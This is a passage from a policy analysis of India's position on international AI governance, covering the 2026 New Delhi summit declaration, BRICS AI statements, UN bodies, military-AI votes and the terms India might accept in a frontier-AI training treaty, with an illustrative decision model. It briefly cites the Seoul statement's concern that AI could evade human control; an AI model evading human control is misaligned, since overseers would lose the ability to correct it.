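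The Indian government also announced voluntary commitments by Indian and foreign AI companies. The companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. In Seoul, by contrast, 16 companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

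The language commitment has some value for safety, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. But it would make models more reliable for Indian users without limiting what anyone builds, which is broadly what India wanted from the whole summit.

### Why Washington and Beijing could both endorse it

The New Delhi summit produced the first main summit text since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. Both had accepted a warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so their rivalry doesn't by itself prevent a host from raising risk. The bigger change since Bletchley was that the Trump administration had taken office and wanted less talk of danger.

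Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", though the declaration did not commit signatories to any. Brookings concludes that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation, though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

The text also suited American exporters. Wide adoption of AI means more customers for American chips, cloud services and models, and the administration used the summit to promote an export programme that would let partners build "sovereign" systems on this technology. Kratsios presented American technology as a route to "strategic autonomy", India's own term, and said that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country. India came to the same conclusion about self-sufficiency, but the June shutdown gave it reason to doubt that it could rely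 on American supply instead.

China's reasons for signing are harder to establish because its government hardly took part. One participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", partly because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. But the declaration contains much that Beijing likes and nothing it would obviously oppose. It respects national sovereignty and favours access for developing countries. It also encourages open-source applications, which helps China because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. It doesn't mention surveillance, human rights or military use. If China had refused to sign, the United States would have been the only superpower behind a text aimed at the Global South.

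India therefore got both governments to sign by not asking either to change anything. This was a diplomatic success for a country that deals with rival blocs at once, but it is not evidence that India could get both governments to sign an agreement that set a limit.

### Critics and defenders

Critics mostly object to the lack of duties. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute in New York, told reporters that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as a sign that the AI industry approved of the declaration. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* says that risks appear only in general terms, often without binding ways to address them. Nolan points out that the signatories called for equitable AI but sidestepped the fact that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise.

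Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) also blames the host, citing India's "visible cosiness" with AI companies whose investment it wanted. The organisation wants middle powers to focus on a few achievable goals, such as red lines for certain capabilities and uses, and a standard way to report incidents. India has the diplomatic weight to lead such an effort, but doing so would risk annoying companies that were promising it tens of billions of dollars.

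The Indian defence is that spreading AI widely matters more than controlling the most advanced systems. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes the emphasis on diffusion and openness for economic reasons similar to Nilekani's. It also sees the endorsement of the text by the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Russia as a great sign.

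Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, defended the commitments more cautiously, calling them "not completely inconsequential". He hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, DFRLab, adds that earlier summits hadn't produced binding standards either. It describes India's focus on health, farming and education as a useful corrective to debates about existential risk.

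Takshashila is right that diffusion would probably do more for most Indians in the next few years than anything the declaration could have included about frontier models. But Russell's hope depends on later summit texts being firmer, and they have become weaker. India signed a warning of catastrophe in 2023 and an agreement to define thresholds in 2024, then hosted the 2026 summit, whose declaration doesn't contain the word "risk".

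### The BRICS statement of 2025

India also works on AI through BRICS, which it founded with Brazil, Russia and China. South Africa joined later, and the group now also includes Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. BRICS leaders issued a long statement on global AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The statement is a much better guide than the New Delhi Declaration to how India might object to a tiered order, because BRICS didn't need the United States to sign it.

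The leaders declare that all countries, whatever their level of development, have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They support each country's right to write its own rules and seek technological autonomy. They also want international cooperation to ease access to AI technology and its "critical components", which almost certainly include chips. A US rule that barred countries like India from building frontier models would conflict with the declaration.

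Whether an equal ceiling on training fits the BRICS leaders' statement is harder to judge. The leaders attach no limit to the right to develop AI, but they want global governance to reduce potential risks, both immediate and long-term. India could sign a ceiling that applied to everyone and argue that it was consistent with the statement. It would have much more trouble making that argument for the MIRI draft's Executive Council, because the leaders want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and developing countries to have a meaningful part in its decisions.

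One paragraph deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The leaders ask for a prudent approach and warn that AGI could increase inequality and create new kinds of dependence if it remained "concentrated in the hands of a few actors", but they also hope it will speed up growth in developing countries. The BRICS leaders mainly fear that others will control AGI, while MIRI fears that nobody will be able to control AGI or more capable AI. A treaty that stopped everyone from building such AI would address both fears, but it would also rule out the growth the BRICS leaders hope AGI will bring.

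The guidelines apply only to the non-military use of AI. Russia and China may have wanted that restriction as much as India did, but it fits India's conduct elsewhere.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi called the statement a positive step in PMO India's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. He asked for global standards to verify the authenticity of digital content, so that people could identify its source and prevent misuse. He also wanted innovation to be given as much importance as governance concerns, according to PMO India's *PM participates in the 17th BRICS Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil* (2025). Standards for labelling deepfakes would regulate how people use AI, and India has been readier to discuss such rules than limits on how capable a model may be.

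### BRICS under India's chairmanship

India took over the chair of BRICS in January 2026. When BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi that May, they couldn't agree on a joint statement because members were divided over the war in Iran, so India issued a chair's statement instead (*Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*, 2026). The dispute doesn't seem to have involved AI. According to NDTV (2026), the document welcomed India's AI summit and committed members to carrying out the Rio statement. BRICS ministers had already made that commitment in a joint media statement in September 2025, at a meeting India chaired (BRICS, 2025).

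The BRICS leaders reached agreement on 12 September after negotiations over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates (Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026)). The English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026) opens with a commitment to sovereign equality and consensus and gives the United Nations the central role in the international system.

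The leaders see AI as an "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. They call for more cooperation to improve access to AI resources, promote trustworthy technology, support science and reduce potential risks, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). Several of these phrases closely match the pillars of India's February summit, so India evidently carried its own agenda into the BRICS text. The brief mention of risks is an addition, with no equivalent in the declaration that Washington signed in February.

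The leaders want people to be paid fairly when companies train AI on their work, but want to balance this against the needs of developing countries. They worry that datasets represent some cultures' knowledge and heritage poorly, and that others may misappropriate that knowledge and heritage. They also plan to share experience on AI in power grids, health and financial security. None of this would limit training, register chips or require inspections.

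The leaders also acknowledged China's World AI Conference in Shanghai and its contribution to cooperation. India agreed to this wording, although it had not joined the new organisation China set up there in July.

The day after the declaration, Modi warned the other leaders, including Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, that the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" could hold back shared progress (Dash, 2026, *BRICS Summit 2026*). Dash doesn't report him naming a country. India had recent grounds for complaint against both superpowers. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, when Indian carmakers needed them, and the United States had cut off the Anthropic models in June. Modi's phrase covered both actions without accusing either country, and Xi could hear it as a criticism of Washington.

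### Leading the Global South from inside Pax Silica

India joined the US-led Pax Silica grouping on 20 February 2026, a day before the New Delhi Declaration came out. Seven months later it presided over a BRICS declaration that backed the Rio statement, which calls for easier access to critical components. In November it signed on to another US-led supply-chain text. No member of either group has publicly told India to choose between them. The United Arab Emirates also belongs to both.

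So far, this has been easy because the texts require little. A country can support access for all in one forum and the protection of sensitive technology in another as long as nobody asks it to act on either. If Russia or Iran asked India for access to a data centre full of Nvidia chips, India couldn't satisfy both sets of partners. It would presumably refuse, because breaking US export rules could cut off Indian companies' own supply, and the BRICS statement doesn't oblige India to share anything.

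India can probably lead the Global South on skills, language data and public services while remaining in Pax Silica. Neither superpower objects to these subjects, and India knows a good deal about them. BRICS parliamentarians again supported equitable access to AI at a meeting in New Delhi in October, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

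India would find it much harder to lead a campaign against American export controls, because Washington could respond by slowing chip licences. A campaign for equal limits backed by penalties would also be much harder, because it would need the agreement of China, which sits in BRICS and can block any joint text. China takes over the BRICS chair from India in 2027, and Switzerland hosts the next AI summit that year, so other governments will write the first drafts.

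### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI's risks and opportunities, and the dialogue gives every government a place to discuss them. Neither can impose limits, and neither deals with military AI.

India supports both bodies. A month before the resolution, it joined the other BRICS leaders in promising to help get them working. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, its junior foreign minister insisted that global talks on AI governance belong at the United Nations. Yet the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither body. DFRLab finds this omission "particularly striking" and sees it as a sign that AI governance is splitting into separate efforts. The BRICS leaders had said governments must avoid such a split "at all costs".

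India's statements before and after the summit make it unlikely that it had stopped supporting UN governance. More likely, the declaration left out UN governance because the United States would not have signed otherwise, given what Kratsios said in New Delhi. If so, India gave up a mention of the UN process to get both superpowers to sign. The concession was small, since the UN bodies carried on regardless, but it suggests that India will set aside its preference for the United Nations to get something it values more.

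### Military AI

India is much more reluctant to sign texts about AI in war. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to develop shared principles. The summits' 2023 call to action had 58 signatories and their 2024 blueprint had 63, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026). India endorsed neither, though both are non-binding.

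Saalman, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that Indian officials are reluctant to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, let alone make commitments. Their public statements mostly concern drones and other uncrewed systems, for tasks ranging from guarding borders to hunting submarines. She also finds signs that India uses AI in producing nuclear-capable missiles. India therefore has active military programmes to protect, but no comparable programmes in frontier models.

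In December 2025, India abstained when the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution urges governments to keep human oversight over any decision to use nuclear weapons and to publish national policies that reflect this. It warns that AI could malfunction, be compromised by a cyberattack, lead operators to trust it too much or leave leaders too little time to decide.

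India doesn't seem to disagree with the central rule. Less than three months later, its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". In *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) thinks India abstained because it was concerned that the resolution didn't fully reflect the security of nuclear-armed states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and might lead to unequal obligations. Ballawar used to work in the foreign ministry's policy planning division, but he was writing in a personal capacity.

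His explanation would fit India's nuclear history, but it fits the resolution less well because, by his own description, the text makes the same demands of every government. India may simply not want a UN document that prompts other countries to ask how its nuclear command system works. If so, fairer wording wouldn't have won India's vote.

Ballawar also reports India's concern that too much attention to AI's risks could lead to the "stigmatization" of technologies that developing countries need. India made this argument about AI and security, but its diplomats could also use it against a limit on frontier training.

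India has taken a similar line on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution that asked the secretary-general to report on them. It wanted to keep the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, where members decide by consensus and India could therefore block any rule. In 2025 India argued there that human judgement and oversight of such weapons were essential.

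### The pattern

| Text | India's response | What it asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Cooperation on frontier risks |
| REAIM call to action, 2023, and blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed neither | Principles for military AI |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Voted against | Views for a UN report |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Help in defining thresholds for severe risks |
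| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed as co-chair | Cooperation on inclusive, sustainable AI |
| BRICS statement on AI, 2025 | Signed | Wider access, and governance through the UN |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Abstained | Human control of nuclear weapons and a published policy |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Signed as host | Voluntary sharing of tools and lessons |
| BRICS New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed as chair | Carrying out the 2025 statement |

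India signs texts about civilian AI and holds back from those about weapons. This pattern explains each of these choices better than a dislike of binding rules does, because none of the texts that India declined would have bound it. Nor does India sign only what it helped to write. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, although Britain led the drafting and the text was blunter about danger than anything India has sponsored since.

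The main exception is China's new AI organisation, which India did not join even though it deals with civilian AI. But joining would have made India a member of a permanent body based in Shanghai, whereas India has joined American-led groups that have no permanent body.

The pattern matters for a frontier treaty because frontier models don't fall clearly on either side. A model that finds software flaws can protect a bank or attack one. If India's defence planners come to see large training runs as a strategic option, India may treat a ceiling on them as it treats texts about its nuclear weapons. Advocates who compare superintelligence to a nuclear attack, as MIRI does, could make this response more likely. India accepted intrusive limits even on weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it had little use for the mustard gas it gave up.

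No government is publicly known to have asked India to accept a binding limit on civilian AI. The nearest precedent is the Seoul statement, in which India agreed that some AI capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, could pose severe risks without safeguards. India hasn't publicly withdrawn from that position, but it left the point out of the declaration it wrote itself.

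## What terms India might accept

India has published no terms for accepting a limit on frontier AI, so they can only be inferred from what it has accepted and refused elsewhere. That record suggests it would care more about who ran the arrangement than about how high the limit was. It would also want assurance that the technology it got in return couldn't disappear within hours, as Fable 5 did. The United States could give that assurance alone, but China would have a say in who ran a treaty led by both superpowers.

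### Status and a vote

India would want a treaty that gives every member the same status. It refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treats all members alike. The leading states could easily agree to this, since the MIRI draft already gives every member nearly the same duties.

Equal status would be harder to get in an American access scheme. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, expects treaty allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain to get the most capable models first, partly because many of them already have procedures for handling controlled technology. India isn't a treaty ally, and he notes that it got export waivers for jet engines and drones only after the White House pushed for them. ORF America's *How to Rebuild the U.S.-India Relationship Through TRUST* proposes a single framework for "trusted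 technology sharing" under TRUST, the two governments' technology initiative. India could probably accept a rank that depended on published criteria, such as the security of its data centres, because it could then move up by meeting them. Washington might agree, since it would still judge whether India had met them.

A vote on the Executive Council is a bigger request. Scher and colleagues want few governments on the council so that the agreement can be changed quickly, with fewer having to consent. India could reasonably be offered a vote without a veto, since a council of seven or eight could still act fast. A veto is unlikely, because the European Union and Japan would ask for one too.

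India followed the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules for eleven years before it had a say in the regime's decisions, so it might tolerate a wait for a full seat in an AI order. But China has used the consensus rule to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India should therefore get its seat written into the founding text, because China could block it again if India joined first and applied for the seat later.

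### Parity with China

Any treaty led by Washington and Beijing would probably give China and India equal duties, since Washington and Beijing would mainly want to restrain each other. India is much less likely to get equal control. It could accept some inequality on the council if China had no direct power over Indian laboratories. A rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which lets each government reject individual inspectors in advance, would allow India to keep Chinese inspectors out. China would presumably reject Indian inspectors in return, but that would do India little harm.

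Some technical proposals would make this problem worse. Finke describes a scheme from earlier research in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores similar vetoes built into chips, including one on training runs that would advance the frontier of AI. Any Indian government would find it hard to give China a key to Indian data centres, even though it would like to hold one to China's.

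### Inspectors and defence laboratories

India already lets foreign inspectors into its civilian reactors and chemical plants, so it would probably let them into civilian data centres too. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, though Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections. Much of the burden of inspections would fall on Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The government would want to protect Indian companies' training methods, and it could ask inspectors to measure the size of a training run before asking to see any code.

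Defence is the hardest term to settle. India kept eight reactors outside safeguards in the nuclear deal, and it would want a similar exemption for military AI. A complete exemption would probably wreck the treaty, because every military would claim one. A defence site with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, while one with 100 would take more than nine months. The leading states could perhaps exempt sites of up to 100 chips, which is enough to develop software for drones, and monitor larger ones from outside through their electricity use. India might accept that if the American and Chinese armed forces accepted the same terms.

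Defence would be easier to settle if the tiered order relied only on export controls. The United States could sell India chips for civilian use and leave Indian military laboratories to find their own, as the nuclear suppliers did with uranium.

### Chips on Indian soil

Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that after the June shutdown, the Indian government started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure to reduce the effect of future restrictions. India would want any agreement to bring chips into the country. This is the easiest term for Washington to grant, because American companies want to sell chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department selected companies for an initiative to expand exports of American AI, according to INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export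 Initiative* (2026).

American officials would mainly worry that Chinese laboratories might get the chips or computing time on them. That same month, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were facing US curbs because they had served as transshipment networks, according to an American analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). Singapore's membership in Pax Silica didn't protect it. India could reduce the risk of diversion by counting its large clusters every quarter and making cloud companies verify their customers' identities. It has its own reasons to keep Chinese laboratories out, which should help persuade Washington.

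*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that a system can run inside a country and still depend on foreign cloud services, models and updates. India would therefore need at least some machines that Indian companies own and can run without a foreign company's help.

### An end date

The MIRI draft would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest ending the restrictions only once certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). That could take decades, and India would want the restrictions to have a fixed end date.

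Finke considers a fixed term that ends with a vote on renewal. This is simple and has good precedent, but AI companies that expected the limits to lapse could prepare to race as soon as the term ended. He also warns that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal. His four-month notice period for leaving in an emergency is fairly short for a treaty, and would rank at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements he cites. India would welcome such a quick exit. A treaty with no exit clause could trap it, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally doesn't allow countries to withdraw from such treaties.

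The leading states would readily accept regular reviews, but they are unlikely to let the ceiling lapse by default, because a deadlock could then end a treaty meant to prevent human extinction. A possible compromise is to keep the ceiling in place but end the council's powers, and with them American and Chinese control, after five years unless most members vote to renew them. India objected to the permanence of the nuclear tiers, and this would answer that objection without weakening the ceiling.

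### What leading states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways countries without frontier AI could gain from it into three types: sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

Payments would suit India least. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. India would be competing with much poorer countries for this money, which wouldn't restore a model that Washington had switched off. Rich countries also have a poor record of keeping such promises. Only five of 31 met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

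Access to models is more useful, but Indians can already buy most of that access. The main obstacle for ordinary users is price. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading Claude model through its API cost $18 a month, about 9 percent of India's monthly GDP per person. The cost of a given level of ability has since fallen, so a subsidy would matter most for the newest models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a more ambitious Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. It could give India access that didn't depend on one government, unless one government controlled the collaborative's chips.

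India would gain most from chips, data and training methods, because these would help it build its own models, but they are also what leading states have the most reason to withhold. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology can narrow the gap between leaders and followers and encourage a follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. They favour cloud computing time as a compromise, partly because the provider can adjust or withdraw it, but that control is a problem for India.

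Dennis and colleagues also explain how sharing can turn into coercion. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. It could also wait until a country depended on a model, then threaten to remove it. Either tactic could leave the other country worse off than if it had never received the offer. They therefore want any promise to share to include credible assurances, but they leave the design of those assurances to later negotiations.

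### A credible access guarantee

The June assurance was only oral. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, calls private diplomatic promises "cheap talk" because a state gives up nothing by making them. It recommends combining several measures that would each be inadequate alone, and the same approach would work for India.

Washington could promise 90 days' written notice before restricting a model that Indians already used. A bank could test a substitute in that time. But if the reason for the restriction was a dangerous flaw, an attacker could exploit it during those 90 days. An emergency exception would have to allow an immediate shutdown, but the agreement could limit the shutdown to 30 days unless American officials explained the danger to a named Indian counterpart. These terms wouldn't have prevented the 19-day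 shutdown in June, but they would have told Indian companies how long they might have to wait.

Notice would be worth more if Washington also promised not to cut off approved Indian users while Americans kept their access. The security argument against this is that American courts can punish a user in Ohio much more easily than one in Pune. India could address that concern by verifying the identities of people who use the most sensitive models and prosecuting those who misuse them.

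India might accept a tiered order if it could get AI from more than one country. If two suppliers each had a 20 percent chance of cutting India off, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 4 percent. If both were subject to US law, it would be close to 20 percent. India therefore needs a supplier outside the United States as well as a second American company. *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* (Punam Singh, 2026) reports a suggestion by Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute that India pool money with Brazil, South Korea and France to build a model, as countries do for physics research at CERN. American officials could object that every new frontier developer makes a dangerous model harder to contain. A joint model a year behind the leaders would raise less concern and still be a useful backup.

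Chinese open-weight models are the cheapest backup source. Chaudhuri thinks letting China's proprietary models find and fix flaws in Indian systems would border on reckless, though he acknowledges that some technical experts consider its open-weight models safe to adapt. India shouldn't give up the open-weight models until it has a replacement, even if Washington asks it to.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes two ways to give a partner country access to a model. Users can reach it through the developer's API, or the developer can transfer the model to a licensed organisation in that country, which then runs its own API. The second would protect India much better, but someone could steal the weights, and nobody could recall them. The United States might therefore allow India to hold only the previous generation of models, encrypted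 on secure machines in India, with a key that Indians could use if the main service stopped without notice.

Washington has more modest options. Carnegie India reported in 2025 that participants in its discussions wanted a formal promise that export controls wouldn't apply to open-weight models, so that Indian developers could build on American ones without fear of those controls. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes a US–India corridor for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's answers. The corridor is meant to help compete with Chinese open-weight models in the Global South. However, US officials fear China will use distillation to copy American models, so the corridor would need strict control over who could query the larger models.

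A reserve of chips would stay useful longer than a reserve of weights, because a chip can run whatever open-weight model is best at the time. Smuggling is the main security concern. Remote controls on the chips could reduce it, but India would have to make sure those controls couldn't also switch off the reserve.

India could ask for compensation each time the US cuts off its access, which would give Washington a reason to keep its promise. Washington would almost certainly refuse to pay damages for a national security decision, and it could argue that a fine might make officials hesitate to shut down a dangerous model. To address that concern, India could exempt any shutdown that applied equally to Americans. It could also make part of its tax relief for foreign data centres conditional on continued access, and withdraw that part after a cutoff instead of requesting payment. Chaudhuri similarly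 argues that India can treat access to its market as something to grant or withhold. However, withdrawing tax relief would make American companies bear the cost of their government's decision.

Equal treatment, notice and a reserve of chips look achievable within a few years, but current-generation weights and direct compensation from the US government don't. Any written promise would have to fit American law, since Congress weakened the fuel assurances in the US-India nuclear deal soon after the two governments agreed on them.

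### A simple decision model

Suppose a treaty offers India access to foreign frontier models if it gives up building its own. India should accept if

(1 − q)A + B > pF + (1 − p)R − C

Here A is the value of guaranteed access, q is the chance of a lasting cutoff, and B is the value of other benefits, such as chips and a seat on the council. On the other side, F is the value of an Indian frontier programme, p is its chance of success, C is its cost, and R is the value of what India could still use outside the agreement.

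For illustration only, A is 100, B is 10, F is 150, R is 70 and C is 20, with q at 20 percent and p at 10 percent. F is higher than A because nobody could switch off India's own model. Accepting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 10 = 90 and refusing is worth 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 70 − 20 = 58, so with these values India should accept.

The formula leaves out a third choice that India would consider, which is to stay outside the order without attempting a frontier programme. This choice is worth R, or 70, and is better than attempting the programme if the programme's chance of success is below 25 percent. The table includes all three choices.

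| Illustrative case | Accept | Refuse and build | Refuse, don't build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 90 | 58 | 70 | Accept |
| Chance of cutoff rises to 45% | 65 | 58 | 70 | Refuse, don't build |
| Programme's chance of success rises to 60% | 90 | 98 | 70 | Refuse and build |
| Chance of cutoff is 45% and R falls to 30 | 65 | 22 | 30 | Accept |

If the other numbers stay the same, India should refuse once the chance of a cutoff passes 40 percent. An annual risk of only 10 percent would reach 41 percent over five years, which could reverse the choice. The programme's cost matters little, because refusing and building would be worth only 78 even if the programme were free.

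In the last row, India accepts an unreliable guarantee because the treaty has made life outside it worse, which is why penalties for outsiders are so powerful. Dennis and colleagues describe this coercion, and the MIRI draft's ban on selling chips to non-members would work the same way. Under today's export controls, by contrast, R is high because Indians can buy most American models without giving anything up.

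The formula also treats a cutoff as a total loss, although India could fall back on other models. If that fallback is worth L, the left side gains a term qL. In the second row, a fallback worth 12 would make accepting slightly better than refusing. The local reserve may therefore matter as much as the promise. An agreement that banned Chinese models or dismantled India's own model-building teams would push L towards zero and could make accepting worse than refusing.

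A related question is how much India should depend on foreigners in general. In Singh and Sengupta's model, the benefits of openness grow more and more slowly while the risk grows in proportion. With O as openness on a scale from 0 to 1, the best level is

O = (1 − α)g / (λe) − 1/k

where α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k set the size and shape of the benefits, λ is sensitivity to risk, and e is the cost of exposure for each unit of openness. A credible guarantee lowers e, so India should open up further once it has one. The model can't say how far, because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

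### What the numbers leave out

The decision model leaves out status. A prime minister could calculate that an AI treaty was worth signing and still refuse it, because voters would see Chinese officials ruling on Indian laboratories. Manmohan Singh's government nearly collapsed over a nuclear deal that gave India most of what it wanted. A loss of status could be added to B as a negative number, but nobody could agree on its size.

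This account also leaves out security. If frontier models give their owners a large advantage in cyberattacks or intelligence, India would care about China's lead as well as its own economic gains. A treaty that froze China's lead would then be worth less to India than one that let India catch up, but more than no treaty if China would otherwise pull further ahead.

The table's biggest omission is the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If the treaty would succeed without India, India would be protected whether or not it joined, so this benefit wouldn't affect its choice. This was roughly its position outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But suppose India's refusal lowered the treaty's chance of holding by 5 percentage points, and avoiding catastrophe were worth 1,000 on the same illustrative scale. Joining would then be worth another 50, enough to outweigh almost everything else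 in the table. An Indian government that took extinction seriously, and believed others would follow its lead, should accept terms that would otherwise look poor.

### Three packages

The packages below are inferences. No government has proposed the second or third, and the first is close to the MIRI draft.

| Term | Would probably refuse | Might sign | Might sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10²³ for further training | 10²⁶ FLOP for everyone | The United States and China stop increasing their largest runs; others report runs above 10²⁵ |
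| Decisions | United States and China only | A vote for India, without a veto | Rotating council under the UN |
| Inspection | American and Chinese inspectors | International staff whom India can reject | Neutral inspectors, starting with the two leaders |
| Defence AI | Same rules as civilian AI | Small sites exempt, larger ones monitored from outside | Left to a later stage |
| Access | Presumption of approval for chip purchases | Written guarantee and a reserve in India | Joint laboratory and shared computing time |
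| Duration | Until the danger has passed | Ten years, with the council's powers up for renewal after five | Review before each new stage |

India would probably refuse the first package because it includes a limit that would stop Sarvam's next large model and gives China control over smaller ones. Refusal would hurt India if members then stopped selling it chips, and it might eventually join. But if India joined under pressure, it would have little reason to enforce the rules on its own engineers, and the treaty would depend on India mainly for that enforcement.

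The second package is much easier for India to accept. Its ceiling is about 135 times the compute used to train Sarvam-105B and about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. American companies would have to shrink their largest runs immediately, while Indian runs, growing fivefold a year, would take about three years to reach the limit. The United States would be harder to persuade, because it would be giving up its lead for a treaty that many safety researchers considered too weak. A ceiling a hundred times higher than MIRI's might not prevent superintelligence, especially as algorithms improved. Scholefield and colleagues find that most proposals include reviews, which could lower the ceiling later, but each reduction would make the package less attractive to India.

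India might sponsor the third package because it would require the leading AI powers to act first, as Rajiv Gandhi's disarmament plan did. No known Indian training run reaches the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect to reach their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, so India could propose the first stage without accepting the last. But neither superpower seems ready to stop scaling up its largest runs, and a plan that places no burden on its sponsor is easy to dismiss as a tactic. India could make its proposal more convincing by registering the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs with a neutral body and inviting inspectors to count them before anyone else agrees to do the same.
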